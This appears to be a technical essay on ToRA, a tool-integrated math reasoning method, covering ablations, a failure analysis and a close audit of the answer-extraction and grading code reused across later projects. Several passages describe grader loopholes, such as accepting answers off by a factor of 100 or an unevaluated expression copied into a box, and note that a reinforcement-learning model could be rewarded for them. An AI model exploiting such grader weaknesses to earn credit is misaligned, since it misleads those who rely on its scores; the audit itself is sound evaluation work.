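An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much the score falls. To test the effect of format, Gou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models on the same amount of MATH data in each of the three formats. They left out output space shaping to keep it from affecting the comparison. The table gives the models' scores on MATH, with GPT-4's in the last row.

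| Model | Text | Program-only | TIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7.2 | 27.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.2 | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 14.9 | 39.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 51.8 | 61.6 |

With tool-integrated reasoning (TIR), the LLaMA-2 models scored on average 29.0 points higher than with text and 6.7 points higher than with programs. The 29.0-point gain probably overstates the benefit of tools. The text scores are identical to those in the main results for LLaMA-2 models fine-tuned on the original human-written solutions in GSM8K and MATH, whereas the TIR models learned from GPT-4's solutions. The gain therefore seems to include the effect of different training solutions, as does the comparison with WizardMath.

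GPT-4 scored 9.8 points higher when it could mix text with code than when it was prompted to write only a program. This is cleaner evidence for the mixed format, because it involved no training and the same team measured both scores. Every LLaMA-2 model gained less than GPT-4, and the 70B model gained the most of them (8.1 points, compared with 5.8 for the 7B). Stronger models apparently benefited more from being able to write text around their code.

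For ToRA, this gain can't have come from much back-and-forth with the interpreter, because ToRA averaged 1.02 rounds per problem and so rarely wrote a second program. Nearly all the benefit of interleaving must have come from the text before the only program, where ToRA could plan, and the text after it, where ToRA could adjust the result and put it in the right form. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether models gain from running code, reading the output and revising their approach, which is the more ambitious idea behind TIR.

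#### Which subjects needed rationales

Gou and colleagues also trained versions of their final models without rationales. Without them, ToRA-Code-34B scored 8.9 points lower on MATH. Its precalculus score fell the most, from 34.6% to 15.8%. Intermediate algebra, algebra and geometry each fell by about ten points, number theory and prealgebra by about five, and counting and probability by only 0.7. The pattern was much the same for the other model sizes.

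Grading may explain part of the large loss in precalculus, because many answers there are matrices or vectors, and a program that prints one in Python's notation may get no credit for a correct result. In number theory, a program can often find the answer by trying every possibility, so there is less to plan. The same should be true of many counting problems, but GPT-4 gained 6.3 points in counting and probability when it could write rationales, so ToRA's rationales in that subject may not have been good enough.

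These losses are relative to models that had been through shaping. Compared with the unshaped ToRA-Code-34B, which scored 47.4%, the version without rationales was only 5.5 points worse. This is close to the 6.7 points from the LLaMA-2 comparison. For the 34B model, the scores can be put in order:

- CodeLLaMA with program-only prompts: 23.9%
- after training, without rationales: 41.9%
- with rationales but no shaping: 47.4%
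- with both: 50.8%

The first step, in which the model learned from examples to write programs for competition problems, brought by far the largest gain. Interleaving and shaping, which gave the method its name and novelty, each added less.

#### What shaping added

Without shaping, MATH scores fell by 4.4 points for ToRA-Code-7B, 3.5 for ToRA-Code-13B, 3.4 for ToRA-Code-34B and 2.4 for ToRA-70B. The 34B model therefore benefited from shaping even though its teacher was an earlier version of itself.

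Most of the improvement came from the correct attempts that the models had sampled. To test this, Gou and colleagues trained 7B and 13B models on sampled attempts alone, again with up to four extra trajectories per problem. On MATH, the 7B model scored 44.6%, the same as with repaired attempts included, and the 13B model scored 46.7%, compared with 48.1% with repairs. On GSM8K, repairs added 1.5 points for the 7B model and 0.9 for the 13B. Gou and colleagues call the contribution of repairs "modest yet significant", but the gains are small for such a resource-intensive procedure, and differences of this size are close to the noise in a single training run and a single test.

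More trajectories per problem also helped. The 7B model's MATH score rose from 40.2% with no extra trajectories to 41.8% with one, 43.4% with two and 44.6% with four. The 13B model gained 2.3 points going from two to four, more than it gained from the first two together. Neither model's score had clearly levelled off at four, and the pool held about twenty new trajectories per problem, so using more of them might have raised the scores further.

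### One hundred failed attempts

To find out what still went wrong, Gou and colleagues read 100 of ToRA's failures on MATH and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 38% |
| Misunderstood diagram | 21% |
| Inappropriate use of a tool | 10% |
| Syntax error | 9% |
| Runtime error, such as a timeout | 9% |
| False negative (the answer was correct) | 5% |
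| Invented facts, or faulty reasoning without any code | 8% |

Each share is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 cases, and 38% could easily have been 33% or 43%. Given the false negatives, ToRA's true score on MATH was perhaps two or three points higher than the published one.

The list includes no arithmetic mistakes, which were common in text-only models. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Minerva solved and the 8-billion version did not, and found incorrect calculations in 70 of them. The two samples aren't really comparable, since Minerva's contains only problems that a larger model could solve, but one would expect this contrast if the interpreter had done the arithmetic for ToRA. ToRA also failed in new ways, and the three categories that involve tools or code add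 up to 28%.

Some of ToRA's reasoning errors were basic. For example, the smallest multiple of 13 greater than 500 is 507, but ToRA answered 513, which is 500 plus 13 and not a multiple of 13.

In another attempt, ToRA made up numbers. The problem gives the sequence 1440, 1716, 1848, …, whose terms are the products of corresponding terms of two arithmetic sequences, and asks for the eighth term. ToRA's program started one sequence at 1440 and the other at 16, with steps of 36 and 2, and returned 50,760. The correct answer is 348. The numbers 16, 36 and 2 do not appear in the problem, and ToRA's starting values give a first product of 23,040 instead of 1440.

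Misusing a tool can also leave the model with no computed answer, so that it guesses. In one problem, three complex numbers have absolute values of 2, 3 and 4, and the task is to find the largest possible sum of the squared distances between them. ToRA used SymPy's `Max`, which picks the largest of several given values but doesn't search for the maximum of an expression. SymPy returned the expression unsolved, and ToRA then gave 25 without a derivation. The correct maximum is 87.

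#### The side of an octagon

In one of the diagram failures, the task is to find the side length of an octagon made from a square with 10-inch sides. Cutting identical isosceles right triangles off the square's corners leaves the octagon, whose sides are all equal. MATH stores its diagrams as drawing commands, so a language model receives them as text. ToRA took the expression 5√2/(1 + √2), about 2.93, from these commands and described it as the length of the octagon's diagonal. Its program then added this to 10, giving an answer of 12.93 inches.

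The number 2.93 is in fact the leg of each triangle. Each side of the square loses one leg at either end, so the correct calculation is

$$10 - 2 \times 2.93 \approx 4.14$$

ToRA had found a useful number and only needed to subtract it twice. The program ran correctly, but the last rationale just repeated the program's output of 12.93 inches, which can't be the side length of an octagon cut from a 10-inch square.

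Gou and colleagues argue that such problems require visual understanding, including the ability to add lines to a diagram, and that SymPy offers little help with them. That may be true of many geometry problems, but this one can be solved from its wording alone. If s is the side of the octagon, each leg is s/√2, so s/√2 + s + s/√2 = 10 and s = 10(√2 − 1). ToRA's failure on this problem could equally be counted as a reasoning error, and the same may be true of other failures among the 21%.

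#### A crash and a wrong recovery

A runtime error shows what happened when ToRA had to continue without its program. The problem asks for positive integers m and n such that

$$\sqrt{23+\sqrt{28}} + \sqrt{23-\sqrt{28}} = \sqrt{m+\sqrt{n}}$$

ToRA wrote a program that used SymPy to solve one equation for two unknowns, and the program crashed. ToRA then wrote that it could solve the problem by hand. It called the two roots on the left side of the equation a and b, and squared both sides to get a² + 2ab + b² = m + √n.

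So far this is the right method. The squares a² and b² add up to 46, because the two √28 terms cancel. The middle term is

$$2ab = 2\sqrt{23^2 - 28} = 2\sqrt{501} = \sqrt{2004}$$

which gives m = 46 and n = 2004. ToRA instead wrote the total as 28 + 2√28 + 23 − √28, with no correct value for 2ab, and concluded that m = 49 and n = 72. Those numbers don't even follow from its own expression.

A numerical check would have exposed the mistake, since the left side of the original equation is about 9.53 and ToRA's answer makes the right side about 7.58. The check takes one line of Python, and ToRA had used only one of its three permitted programs, but the loop stopped once it had written the wrong pair in a box.

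## How ToRA's evaluation code extracts and grades an answer

All of ToRA's scores depend on two short Python files. The first finds the final answer in a trajectory and tidies it, and the second compares it with the reference answer. Gou and colleagues based the comparison on the grader that Hendrycks and colleagues released with MATH, and checked it by hand on MATH to keep false positives and false negatives low. The rules in both files are simple, and they accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

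The evaluation code for DeepSeek-Coder, a family of code-writing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a copy of ToRA's extractor and a matching grader. A comment at the top of the extractor gives ToRA's repository as its source. As far as one can tell from the ToRA paper, the copies behave like the originals. Gou and colleagues print the extracted answer and verdict for seven failed attempts, and applying the copied rules by hand gives the same answer and verdict in all seven.

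### Finding the answer

The extractor looks for the answer in four places and uses the first one it finds:

1. the text after the last "boxed";
2. the text after the last "he answer is";
3. the output of the last program;
4. the last number in the text.

The code then keeps only the first line of the extracted answer and removes a colon from the start or a full stop from the end.

The extractor looks for the last "boxed" in the model's output. If an opening brace follows, it counts braces until it reaches the matching one, so it can extract a fraction intact. Because it searches for the word "boxed" rather than the LaTeX command, later prose can replace the answer. If a model writes `\boxed{12}` and then adds, "The boxed value is in inches," the extracted answer is "value is in inches". If a model boxes x = 3 and then y = 5 separately, the extractor keeps only the 5.

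The extractor looks for "he answer is", without the T, so it matches both "The answer is" and "the answer is". It takes everything after the phrase as the answer. For example, it extracts "88 because x must be positive" from "The answer is 88 because x must be positive", and the grader rejects it.

The search for the last number is the crudest of the four methods. It extracts 4 from "the probability is 3/4". It also deletes commas before searching so that 7,832 counts as one number, but this turns the roots "1,2" into 12.

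Because the code has so many fallbacks, it extracts some kind of answer from nearly every attempt. When Gou and colleagues graded 5,000 released solutions from ToRA-Code-34B, only two yielded no answer.

### When a program's output becomes the answer

The fallback to program output made an error message ToRA's answer to the graph problem on which all three of its programs crashed. The problem asks for the sum of the integers x from 0 to 8 for which a function h(x) is greater than x, and the correct answer is 26. ToRA had written neither a box nor "the answer is", so the extractor took the last output, `SyntaxError: invalid decimal literal`. The cleaning step deleted the spaces, and the grader compared `SyntaxError:invaliddecimalliteral` with 26.

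This did no harm, because an error message won't match a reference answer. But if the third program had printed 26, ToRA would have received full credit under the same rule, even though the loop had ended before the model received the output.

Giving that credit is arguably fair, because program-only methods are scored the same way, and it would be odd to give a model less for the same program because it had also written some text. But in tool-integrated reasoning (TIR), the model is meant to read the output and decide what to do with it. A model's program might print 26, and the model might write that this can't be right, then run out of space before finishing a second program. The extractor would then credit 26, even though the model had just rejected it.

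The effect must be small for ToRA, because it usually wrote one program and then a boxed answer. It could be larger for models that take many rounds or seldom box their answers. inclusionAI (2025), an AI group at the Chinese company Ant Group, chose a stricter rule for the crudest fallback, the search for the last number. The scoring script for AReaL, its system for training models by reinforcement learning, skips that search for a model's answer but keeps it for the reference solution. This is sensible because the last number in a model's text can match by luck, while the reference solution is known to be right.

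### Cleaning the string

About two dozen small rules then put the answer into a standard form. The table shows what some of them do.

| Extracted text | After cleaning |
|---|---|
| `\dfrac12` | `\frac{1}{2}` |
| `12.0` | `12` |
| `35\%` | `35` |
| `k = 5` | `5` |
| `90^\circ` | `90` |
| `5\text{ inches}` | `5` |
| `2 \cdot 3` | `23` |
| `3 and 5` | `35` |

Most of these changes are harmless and keep many correct answers from being marked wrong, but the last two are mistakes. The code deletes `\cdot`, the LaTeX command for a multiplication dot, and then removes the spaces, so 2 · 3 becomes 23. A model that boxes 2 · 3 is marked wrong if the reference is 6, but would be marked right if the reference were 23. The code deletes the word "and" in the same way.

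The code cleans the reference answer in the same way, so these rules are safer than they look. If the model and the reference both write 2 · 3⁵, the code damages both identically and they still match. The damage matters only when the two use different notation, which is also when the grader has to determine whether they are equivalent.

A couple of the rules have no effect. One is meant to simplify +∞ but misspells `\infty` as `\inity`. Another removes quotation marks from a copy of the answer and then discards the copy.

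### Comparing numbers

If both answers are plain numbers, the grader compares them numerically and runs no further checks. It allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000. It also accepts an answer that matches the reference answer divided or multiplied by 100.

The grader accepts answers that differ from the reference by a factor of 100 to allow for percentages. Because the cleaning step deletes percent signs, an answer of 0.35 would otherwise fail when the reference is 35%. But the grader applies this rule to every number, even when the problem doesn't involve percentages. If the reference is 7, it accepts 700 and 0.07. In a word problem about money, an answer of 700 instead of 7 may well mean that the model confused dollars with cents, a mistake the test should catch. The rule also applies to coordinates, so the grader accepts (700, 3) when the reference is (7, 3).

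The tolerance of one part in 10,000 makes no difference for small integers, but from about 10,000 upwards, an integer can be off by one and still pass. On GSM-Hard, a reference answer of 8,714,250 would allow an error of about 870. This is generous for a test of arithmetic and favors models that calculate in text over models that run code. In AReaL's version of the grader, inclusionAI commented that the relative tolerance significantly affects GSM-Hard results.

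The test for a plain number can also cause grading errors, because it deletes commas before parsing the answer in Python. Suppose a problem asks for a list of primes and the reference answer is 3,5,7,11. The grader converts this to 35,711, and it converts a model's answer of 3,5,7,13 to 35,713. The difference of 2 is within the tolerance, which is about 3.6 for numbers of that size, so the grader accepts the wrong list.

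Grading fails in a similar way for numbers in other bases. One of the worked examples in ToRA's prompt has the answer `10001_2`, which is binary for 17. Python allows underscores between the digits of a number, as in `1_000_000`, so it reads `10001_2` as 100,012. If a model answers `10000_2`, which is 16, Python reads it as 100,002. The difference of 10 is just within the tolerance, so the wrong answer passes. A model that answers `10001` without the subscript is marked wrong, because 10,001 is far outside the tolerance.

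### Comparing expressions, lists and intervals

When at least one answer is not a plain number, the grader starts with a string comparison. It first deletes all braces and round brackets from both answers. This lets `x^{2}` match `x^2`, and (x + 1) match x + 1, but brackets often carry meaning:

| Model's answer | Reference answer | Both without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| `2(x+1)` | `2x+1` | `2x+1` |
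| `\frac{1}{23}` | `\frac{12}{3}` | `\frac123` |
| `\frac{1}{12}` | `\frac{11}{2}` | `\frac112` |
| `x^{2y}` | `x^2y` | `x^2y` |

The grader accepts all four. The second pair is unlikely to come up, since a reference answer would normally be given as 4 instead of 12/3. In the third pair both fractions are in lowest terms, but a model would hardly ever reach 1/12 when the answer is 11/2. The first pair is more worrying, because turning 2(x + 1) into 2x + 1 is the kind of slip people make when they multiply out a bracket.

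Intervals are probably a more common problem, because forgetting to exclude an endpoint is a common error in questions about domains and inequalities. In the usual notation, [0, 1] includes both endpoints and [0, 1) leaves out the 1. SymPy prints lists of solutions in square brackets, and MATH's references often have none, so the grader strips the outer brackets from both answers before comparing them if the model's answer has a matching pair of square brackets and the reference doesn't start with a round one. If the model answers [0, 1] and the reference is [0, 1), both become "0,1" and the wrong interval passes. A model that answers [0, 1) when the reference is [0, 1] does not pass at this step, because its answer has no matching pair and the grader leaves the square bracket in place.

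If the strings still differ and both answers have the same kind of outer brackets, the grader splits the answers at the commas and compares the pieces in order. This works well for coordinates. For (1, 4.5) and (1, 9/2), it matches the two 1s as numbers and passes 4.5 and 9/2 to SymPy, which finds them equal.

The fixed order is wrong for sets of solutions. Gou and colleagues' example of a false negative asks for all the real roots of

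$$(12x-1)(6x-1)(4x-1)(3x-1) = 5$$

SymPy returned `[-1/12, 1/2]`, and ToRA copied the two roots into its box in that order. The reference lists 1/2 first. The grader doesn't split either answer into separate roots because neither has outer brackets, and if it had split them, it would have compared −1/12 with 1/2. A model that copies SymPy's lists will lose credit whenever the reference uses a different order. Sorting both lists before the comparison would fix most such cases.

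The grader's final check uses SymPy. It tries to parse each answer as LaTeX and, if that fails, as ordinary SymPy code. It then subtracts one from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero. For example, it recognizes that x/7 + 2/7 equals (x + 2)/7, which is a test case in the file.

If the difference doesn't simplify to zero, the grader evaluates both expressions as decimals and accepts the answer if they agree to one part in 1,000. This is ten times looser than the rule for plain numbers. It accepts 0.667 for 2/3, which is a correct rounding, but it also accepts 1,025 when the reference is `2^{10}`. If the reference were written as 1,024, the grader would apply the stricter rule and reject 1,025.

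### An infinite sum in the box

The decimal comparison gives reason to doubt one of ToRA's listed successes, in which ToRA boxed an infinite sum without evaluating it to 1/2. Gou and colleagues don't report whether the grader accepted this answer, but the grading rules suggest how it could have passed.

The string comparison would have failed, since the boxed text looks nothing like `\frac{1}{2}`. Simplifying the difference would probably have failed too, because SymPy had already been unable to find a closed form when ToRA's program asked for one. That leaves the decimal comparison. SymPy can add up a series numerically even when it can't find an exact value, and this series converges very fast. Because neighbouring terms cancel, the first n terms add up to

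$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{(n+2)!}$$

After five terms the total is 1/2 − 1/5,040, or about 0.4998. The grader accepts answers within 0.0005 of 0.5, so five terms are enough for a match.

If the grader did accept the answer, then the grader calculated the sum and ToRA only restated the question. A model could do the same on any problem that asks for the value of an expression SymPy can evaluate, by copying the expression into a box and leaving the grader to evaluate it. A human marker would give no credit for this, but it is hard to write a rule for how far a final answer should be simplified, because most people would accept √2/2 and 2¹⁰⁰, which are also unevaluated expressions.

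This probably did not inflate ToRA's scores much, because ToRA was trained on trajectories that nearly always end in a finished answer, and SymPy usually returns one.

### How many correct answers the grader missed

The only published measure of the grader's errors on ToRA's own work is the sample of 100 failures, 5 of which were correct answers. ToRA-Code-34B solved 50.8% of MATH, so it failed on 49.2%. If 5% of those failures were really correct, the score was about 2.5 points too low:

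$$0.05 \times 49.2 \approx 2.5$$

The true score would then be about 53.3%, and the grader would have wrongly rejected roughly 120 of the 5,000 answers.

Five cases give only a rough estimate of the undercount. A standard 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 100 runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the undercount could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.6 points. Gou and colleagues would have had to read about 450 failures to estimate it to within a point either way. They also don't name the ToRA model that produced the sample. For a weaker model with more failures, the same 5% would equal slightly more points.

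The estimate also accounts only for correct answers that the grader rejected. Gou and colleagues read only failures, so they could not find wrong answers that it had accepted. If 2% of the accepted answers were wrong, the corrected score would fall by about a percentage point. The hand-worked examples show that such false positives are possible, but not how many there were.

Some grading errors cancel out when two models are compared using the same grader, as long as the models write their answers in a similar way. The errors don't cancel if one model writes LaTeX and the other prints Python output.

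### Raw program output against LaTeX

That difference in notation affects the ablation in which ToRA wrote no rationales. Gou and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that rationales help the model plan, correct errors and finalize answers. But finalizing an answer includes translating SymPy's notation into the LaTeX used in the reference answers.

The evaluation code has a separate branch for program-only prompts. It skips the search for a box and passes the last program's whole output to the cleaning step and then to the grader. Whether a correct result passes depends on its form:

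| Reference answer | Program prints | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `12` | `12` | accepted |
| `\frac{4}{13}` | `4/13` | accepted |
| `\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}` | `sqrt(2)/2` | rejected |
| `\frac{\pi}{3}` | `pi/3` | rejected |
| `(-5,5)` | `Interval.open(-5, 5)` | rejected |
| `\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}` | `Matrix([[0, 1], [1, 0]])` | rejected |

The square root is the most surprising of these, because SymPy can parse `sqrt(2)/2` as written. The cleaning step turns it into `\frac{sqrt(2)}{2}`, which mixes LaTeX and Python notation. The grader tries the LaTeX parser first, and that parser reads `sqrt` without a backslash as four variables, s, q, r and t. The resulting expression has no numerical value, so it can't match 0.707. For the matrix, SymPy can parse the program's output but not the reference.

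A model that writes a final rationale avoids these problems by copying the result into a box in the right notation. The final rationales in ToRA's worked examples on the projection matrix and the inequality do little else. This is useful for presenting an answer to a person, but it isn't mathematical reasoning, and a few lines of code could do it. SymPy's `latex` function, for example, converts SymPy expressions to LaTeX.

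The losses by subject fit this objection fairly well, since the largest was in precalculus and the smallest in counting and probability, where most answers are integers or simple fractions. But precalculus could also have lost the most because its problems need more planning. Number theory and prealgebra also lost about five points each. Most of their answers are plain numbers that print the same way in Python and LaTeX, so notation can't explain much of that loss, apart from the occasional answer in another base.

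If rationales really add five points in every subject, which is a rough guess, then notation would account for about four of the 8.9 points that ToRA-Code-34B lost overall. The true share could be much smaller, particularly if the program-only models had learned to print LaTeX. Settling this would require converting the printed results and grading them again, but Gou and colleagues released outputs only for their two best models, not for the ablation.

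GPT-4's program-only score may have the same problem. With prompts from Gao and colleagues' PAL method, the code runs GPT-4's program and grades the printed output. If Gou and colleagues used that setting without converting the output, GPT-4's 51.8% is too low by an unknown amount, and so is its one-point lead over ToRA-Code-34B. Part of GPT-4's ten-point gain from switching to ToRA's format would also come from notation.

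Programmers at NVIDIA seem to have run into the same difficulty. *VLMEvalKit / math_utils /grader.py*, a file with a 2024 NVIDIA copyright notice, is a revised version of the grader in a copy of VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that handle images. It converts SymPy's intervals into ordinary brackets, replaces π with its decimal value and tries SymPy's own notation before LaTeX. Its rule for comparing `Matrix(...)` with a LaTeX matrix probably never takes effect. The rule searches the reference for `"\begin{pmatrix}"`, but `\b` means a backspace character in an ordinary Python string, so the search will not find a LaTeX matrix.

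### Where the code went

ToRA's grader can be traced through later projects because programmers who reuse code often credit the source in a comment at the top of the file. ToRA's grader itself reused earlier code. The credits in the grader that DeepSeek-Coder uses list Hendrycks and colleagues' MATH release, CRITIC (an earlier project of Gou's on models that correct themselves with tools) and OpenAI's PRM800K, the data that Lightman and colleagues released.

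Later files add ToRA to that list. The grader for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba, credits ToRA and DeepSeek-Math, and other projects have adapted that grader. A file in inclusionAI's AReaL gives the same credits, and another AReaL file splits a solution into parts with ToRA's labels, "rationale", "program" and "output". The NVIDIA file also credits ToRA. Some of the rules that spread with ToRA's code are older than ToRA, and the credits don't show which lines came from which project.

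Scores from projects that share the same original code still aren't comparable, because each project changed the grading rules. GAIR Lab says ToRA and DeepSeek-Coder have used its *math evaluation harness*. In the toolkit's notes, the lab warns that results from different evaluation frameworks can vary by more than 5%, which is more than output space shaping added to ToRA's score on MATH.

Unlike the version in DeepSeek-Coder, AReaL's grader compares LaTeX matrices entry by entry and treats two equations as the same if one is the other multiplied by −1. It also tightens the decimal comparison from one part in 1,000 to one part in 10,000. But it still allows answers to differ by a factor of 100 and deletes commas and brackets, so it accepts 700 for 7, the list 3,5,7,13 for 3,5,7,11, and 2(x + 1) for 2x + 1.

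The file ends with pairs of answers for testing, most of them disabled. One pair compares x + 1 with x + 2n + 1, and another compares (1 + √5)/2 with 2. The NVIDIA file has a similar test with "6" and "6,-2", presumably to check whether giving only one of two roots gets credit. The tests don't include the expected results, but they look like cases where someone had caught a grading mistake.

Such mistakes matter more in AReaL than in ToRA, because a reinforcement learning system can use the grader's output as the reward. A false positive in ToRA's evaluation raised a published score by 0.02 points. During training, a false positive rewards the model for a wrong answer and makes similar answers more likely. If the grader accepted a boxed sum that hadn't been evaluated, training would do little to teach the model to work the sum out.

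## What happens when different graders score the same answers

Gou and colleagues estimated their grader's errors by reading 100 attempts it had rejected. A more thorough test is to have people mark every answer in a fixed set and run several graders on that same set. Any differences in the graders' scores must then come from the graders.

Zhang, Li and Fan (2024) ran such a test in *MARIO Eval*. They fine-tuned a DeepSeek-Math model on MATH's training problems and collected its answers to the MATH test set and to GaoKao2023, a set of 385 high-school problems named after China's university entrance exam. They also collected ToRA-70B's answers to GaoKao2023. The table shows the percentage of answers on which each grader matched the human marking.

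| Grader | MATH | GaoKao2023 | GaoKao2023, answers from ToRA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MATH grader | 92.51 | 91.39 | 92.21 |
| ToRA's grader | 86.08 | 87.24 | 95.06 |
| DeepSeek-Math's grader | 86.46 | 88.43 | 92.47 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 95.03 | 93.77 | not tested |
| MARIO Eval, rules only | 97.23 | 96.74 | 98.96 |
| MARIO Eval with GPT-3.5 | 98.59 | 97.03 | not tested |

On MATH, ToRA's grader disagreed with people on about one answer in seven. The older, simpler grader by Hendrycks and colleagues agreed with people more often, and so did GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from before GPT-4.

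In the last column, ToRA's grader agreed with people on 95.06% of the 385 answers, misjudging 19, while MARIO Eval's rules misjudged 4. The 95.06% is weak evidence that ToRA's grader suits ToRA's answers, because ToRA-70B got most of these problems wrong and wrong answers are usually easy to reject. A grader that rejected every answer would have agreed with people more than half the time.

### Comparing answers by type

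MARIO Eval's rules first classify the answer as a real number, complex number, set, interval, vector, matrix, expression, function, equation or inequality, with an eleventh category for anything else. The type matters because the same string can mean different things, as when (1, 2) is either a point or the open interval between 1 and 2. Order matters in a vector but not in a set, so 5, 3, 2 should match 2, 3, 5 only if the expected answer is a set.

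The program has two basic tests, one for real numbers and one for expressions. It compares larger objects by applying these tests to their parts. For example, two matrices match if their entries match, and an entry of 4.5 can match an entry of 9/2.

The rules infer the type from the answer strings, which is often not enough. When the rules reject an answer or crash, GPT-3.5 reads the question and the reference answer and names the type, and the program repeats the comparison with that type. If this second comparison crashes, GPT-3.5 decides whether the answers are equivalent. The program doesn't recheck answers that the rules accept, so this fallback can't catch a wrong answer that was marked correct.

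When Zhang and colleagues added the same fallback to ToRA's grader, agreement on MATH rose from 86.08% to 96.69%. The fallback only turns rejections into acceptances, so at least 10.6 of the original 13.9 points of disagreement must have been false negatives.

### Whether the test included ToRA's cleaning step

A grader that wrongly rejected a tenth of all answers would be much worse than Gou and colleagues' sample suggested. But Zhang and colleagues list eight correct answers as rejected by ToRA's grader, and one of them is (1.0, 4.5), where the reference answer is (1, 9/2). ToRA's rules accept that pair, and the grader's file includes a nearly identical pair among its test cases.

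The likely explanation is that ToRA's comparison file is meant for answers that the other file has already cleaned. The answers that Zhang and colleagues print still contain LaTeX commands such as `\left` and the dollar signs that mark mathematics. The comparison file doesn't recognize a pair of coordinates if the string starts with a dollar sign instead of a bracket.

Applying the rules by hand shows what the cleaning step would have changed:

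| Model's answer | Reference answer | Verdict after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| `$(1.0, 4.5)$` | `\left(1,\frac{9}{2}\right)` | accepted |
| `$-4(x - 3)(x + 3)$` | `4(3-x)(3+x)` | accepted |
| `$1,599.00$` | `1599 \text{ dollars}` | accepted |
| `(1.4142135623730951,5.497787143782138,-6)` | `\left( \sqrt{2}, \frac{7 \pi}{4}, -6 \right)` | rejected |
| `$[-2, 1)$` | `x \in [-2, 1)` | rejected |
| `$f(x) = \frac{e(x + 1)}{4}$` | `y=\frac{e}{4}x+\frac{e}{4}` | rejected |
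| `5, 3, 2` | `2, 3, 5` | rejected |
| `-2,6` | `6,-2` | rejected |

The comparison file rejects all eight answers without cleaning, as Zhang and colleagues report, but accepts three with it. So they probably ran the comparison file alone, although they write only that they used the official repositories. The original MATH grader does its cleaning inside the comparison function, so nobody can skip it by accident. This may be why its score was six points higher than a more capable grader's.

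The other five rejections come from real weaknesses in ToRA's code. The answer with √2 fails because SymPy's LaTeX parser reads `\pi` as an unknown, like x, so the code can't compare the term containing it with 5.4978. The cleaning step should delete `x\in`, but it misses this in one reference that has a space after the x, because the code removes spaces only later. It also deletes "y=" from the start of an answer but not "f(x)=". The last two answers fail because they list their solutions in a different order from the reference.

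The 86.08% therefore probably reflects only half of ToRA's grader, without the cleaning step, so it does not show that ToRA's published scores were far too low. It is unclear how much the cleaning step would have recovered, because the eight examples are illustrations, not a random sample.

### Factoring 36 − 4x²

The second row of the table comes from a problem that asks the solver to factor 36 − 4x² completely. Zhang and colleagues present it as a success for symbolic comparison, because −4(x − 3)(x + 3) is correct and a string comparison rejects it. But consider a model that simply boxes 36 − 4x². A symbolic grader subtracts the reference from the answer:

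$$(36 - 4x^2) - 4(3-x)(3+x) = 36 - 4x^2 - 4(9 - x^2) = 0$$

The difference is zero, so the grader accepts an answer that only repeats the question. It would also accept 4(9 − x²), which is only partly factored. A string comparison correctly rejects both.

Types don't help here, because the factored and unfactored versions are both expressions. GPT-3.5 could probably infer from the question that the answer had to be factored, but MARIO Eval never runs it on an answer that has already passed. A programmer could write a special check for factoring, but the grader would first have to detect that the question requires it. "Expand", "simplify" and "write as a single fraction" would each need their own check.

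### One set of answers and three scores

Grading can also change a score by far more than a few points. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, attempted each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 eight times. Three scorers graded the same 4,000 responses and gave the model scores of 18.55%, 78.15% and 96.35%.

The prompt required the model to end with a line starting with "Answer:". The first scorer looked for that line in the last 300 characters, tidied what followed and compared it with the reference as a string. But Qwen3 had been trained to put final answers in a box, and it often did that instead. The first scorer found no answer in those responses and marked them wrong.

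The second scorer uses the same string comparison but looks for a boxed answer if there is no "Answer:" line. This raised the score by 59.60 points (2,384 responses), which is the part of the gap due to answer extraction.

The third scorer is Math-Verify, a grading library from Hugging Face. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Math-Verify repairs malformed LaTeX and converts the answer into a SymPy expression. It then compares the answer with the reference as a string and as a number, and checks whether the difference between them simplifies to zero. Math-Verify added another 18.20 points. The answers it recovered included 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8.

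*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes those 18.20 points to the equivalence check, but Math-Verify also uses its own extraction method, which may explain part of the difference. The same experiment included AIME problems, whose answers are all integers and hardly need an equivalence check. On those, switching from the second scorer to Math-Verify added only 2.5 points for the 2024 papers and 1.25 for 2025. If extraction matters about as much on MATH-500, it accounts for one to three of the 18.20 points and equivalence for the rest.

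Nobody marked these responses by hand, so the highest score, 96.35%, may include false positives. One listed recovery is x² − 2x + 1 where the reference is (x − 1)². Whether that deserves credit depends on whether the problem asked for a factored answer.

The choice of scorer also changes which model looks better. Qwen3-14B scored 35.05% with the first scorer, almost twice as much as the smaller Qwen3-8B. With the other two scorers it got 71.73% and 94.53%, both lower than Qwen3-8B's scores.

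The choice of grader can also change the measured effect of training. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, which also led it to use less LaTeX and to write "Answer:" as the prompt asked. Its score then rose by 66 points with the first scorer, rose by 7.5 with the second and fell by 3.35 with Math-Verify. Much of that fall was also a grading error, because Math-Verify couldn't extract answers such as a name or a letter from a plain "Answer:" line. Adding a second pass for those lines recovered 3.23 points, so the training had barely changed how many problems the model solved.

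### Testing graders on rewritten answers

To avoid marking thousands of answers by hand, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal. If a grader rejected one of these rewrites, that was a false negative. Other rewrites did change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, and if a grader accepted one of these, that was a false positive.

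Xin tested four graders, each only on the kinds of rewriting it was meant to handle. String rules derived from DeepSeek-Math accepted 95.2% of the equivalent answers. A grader that compares strings, then numbers, then SymPy expressions accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% when set to look for LaTeX and 53.8% when set to look for plain expressions. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs.

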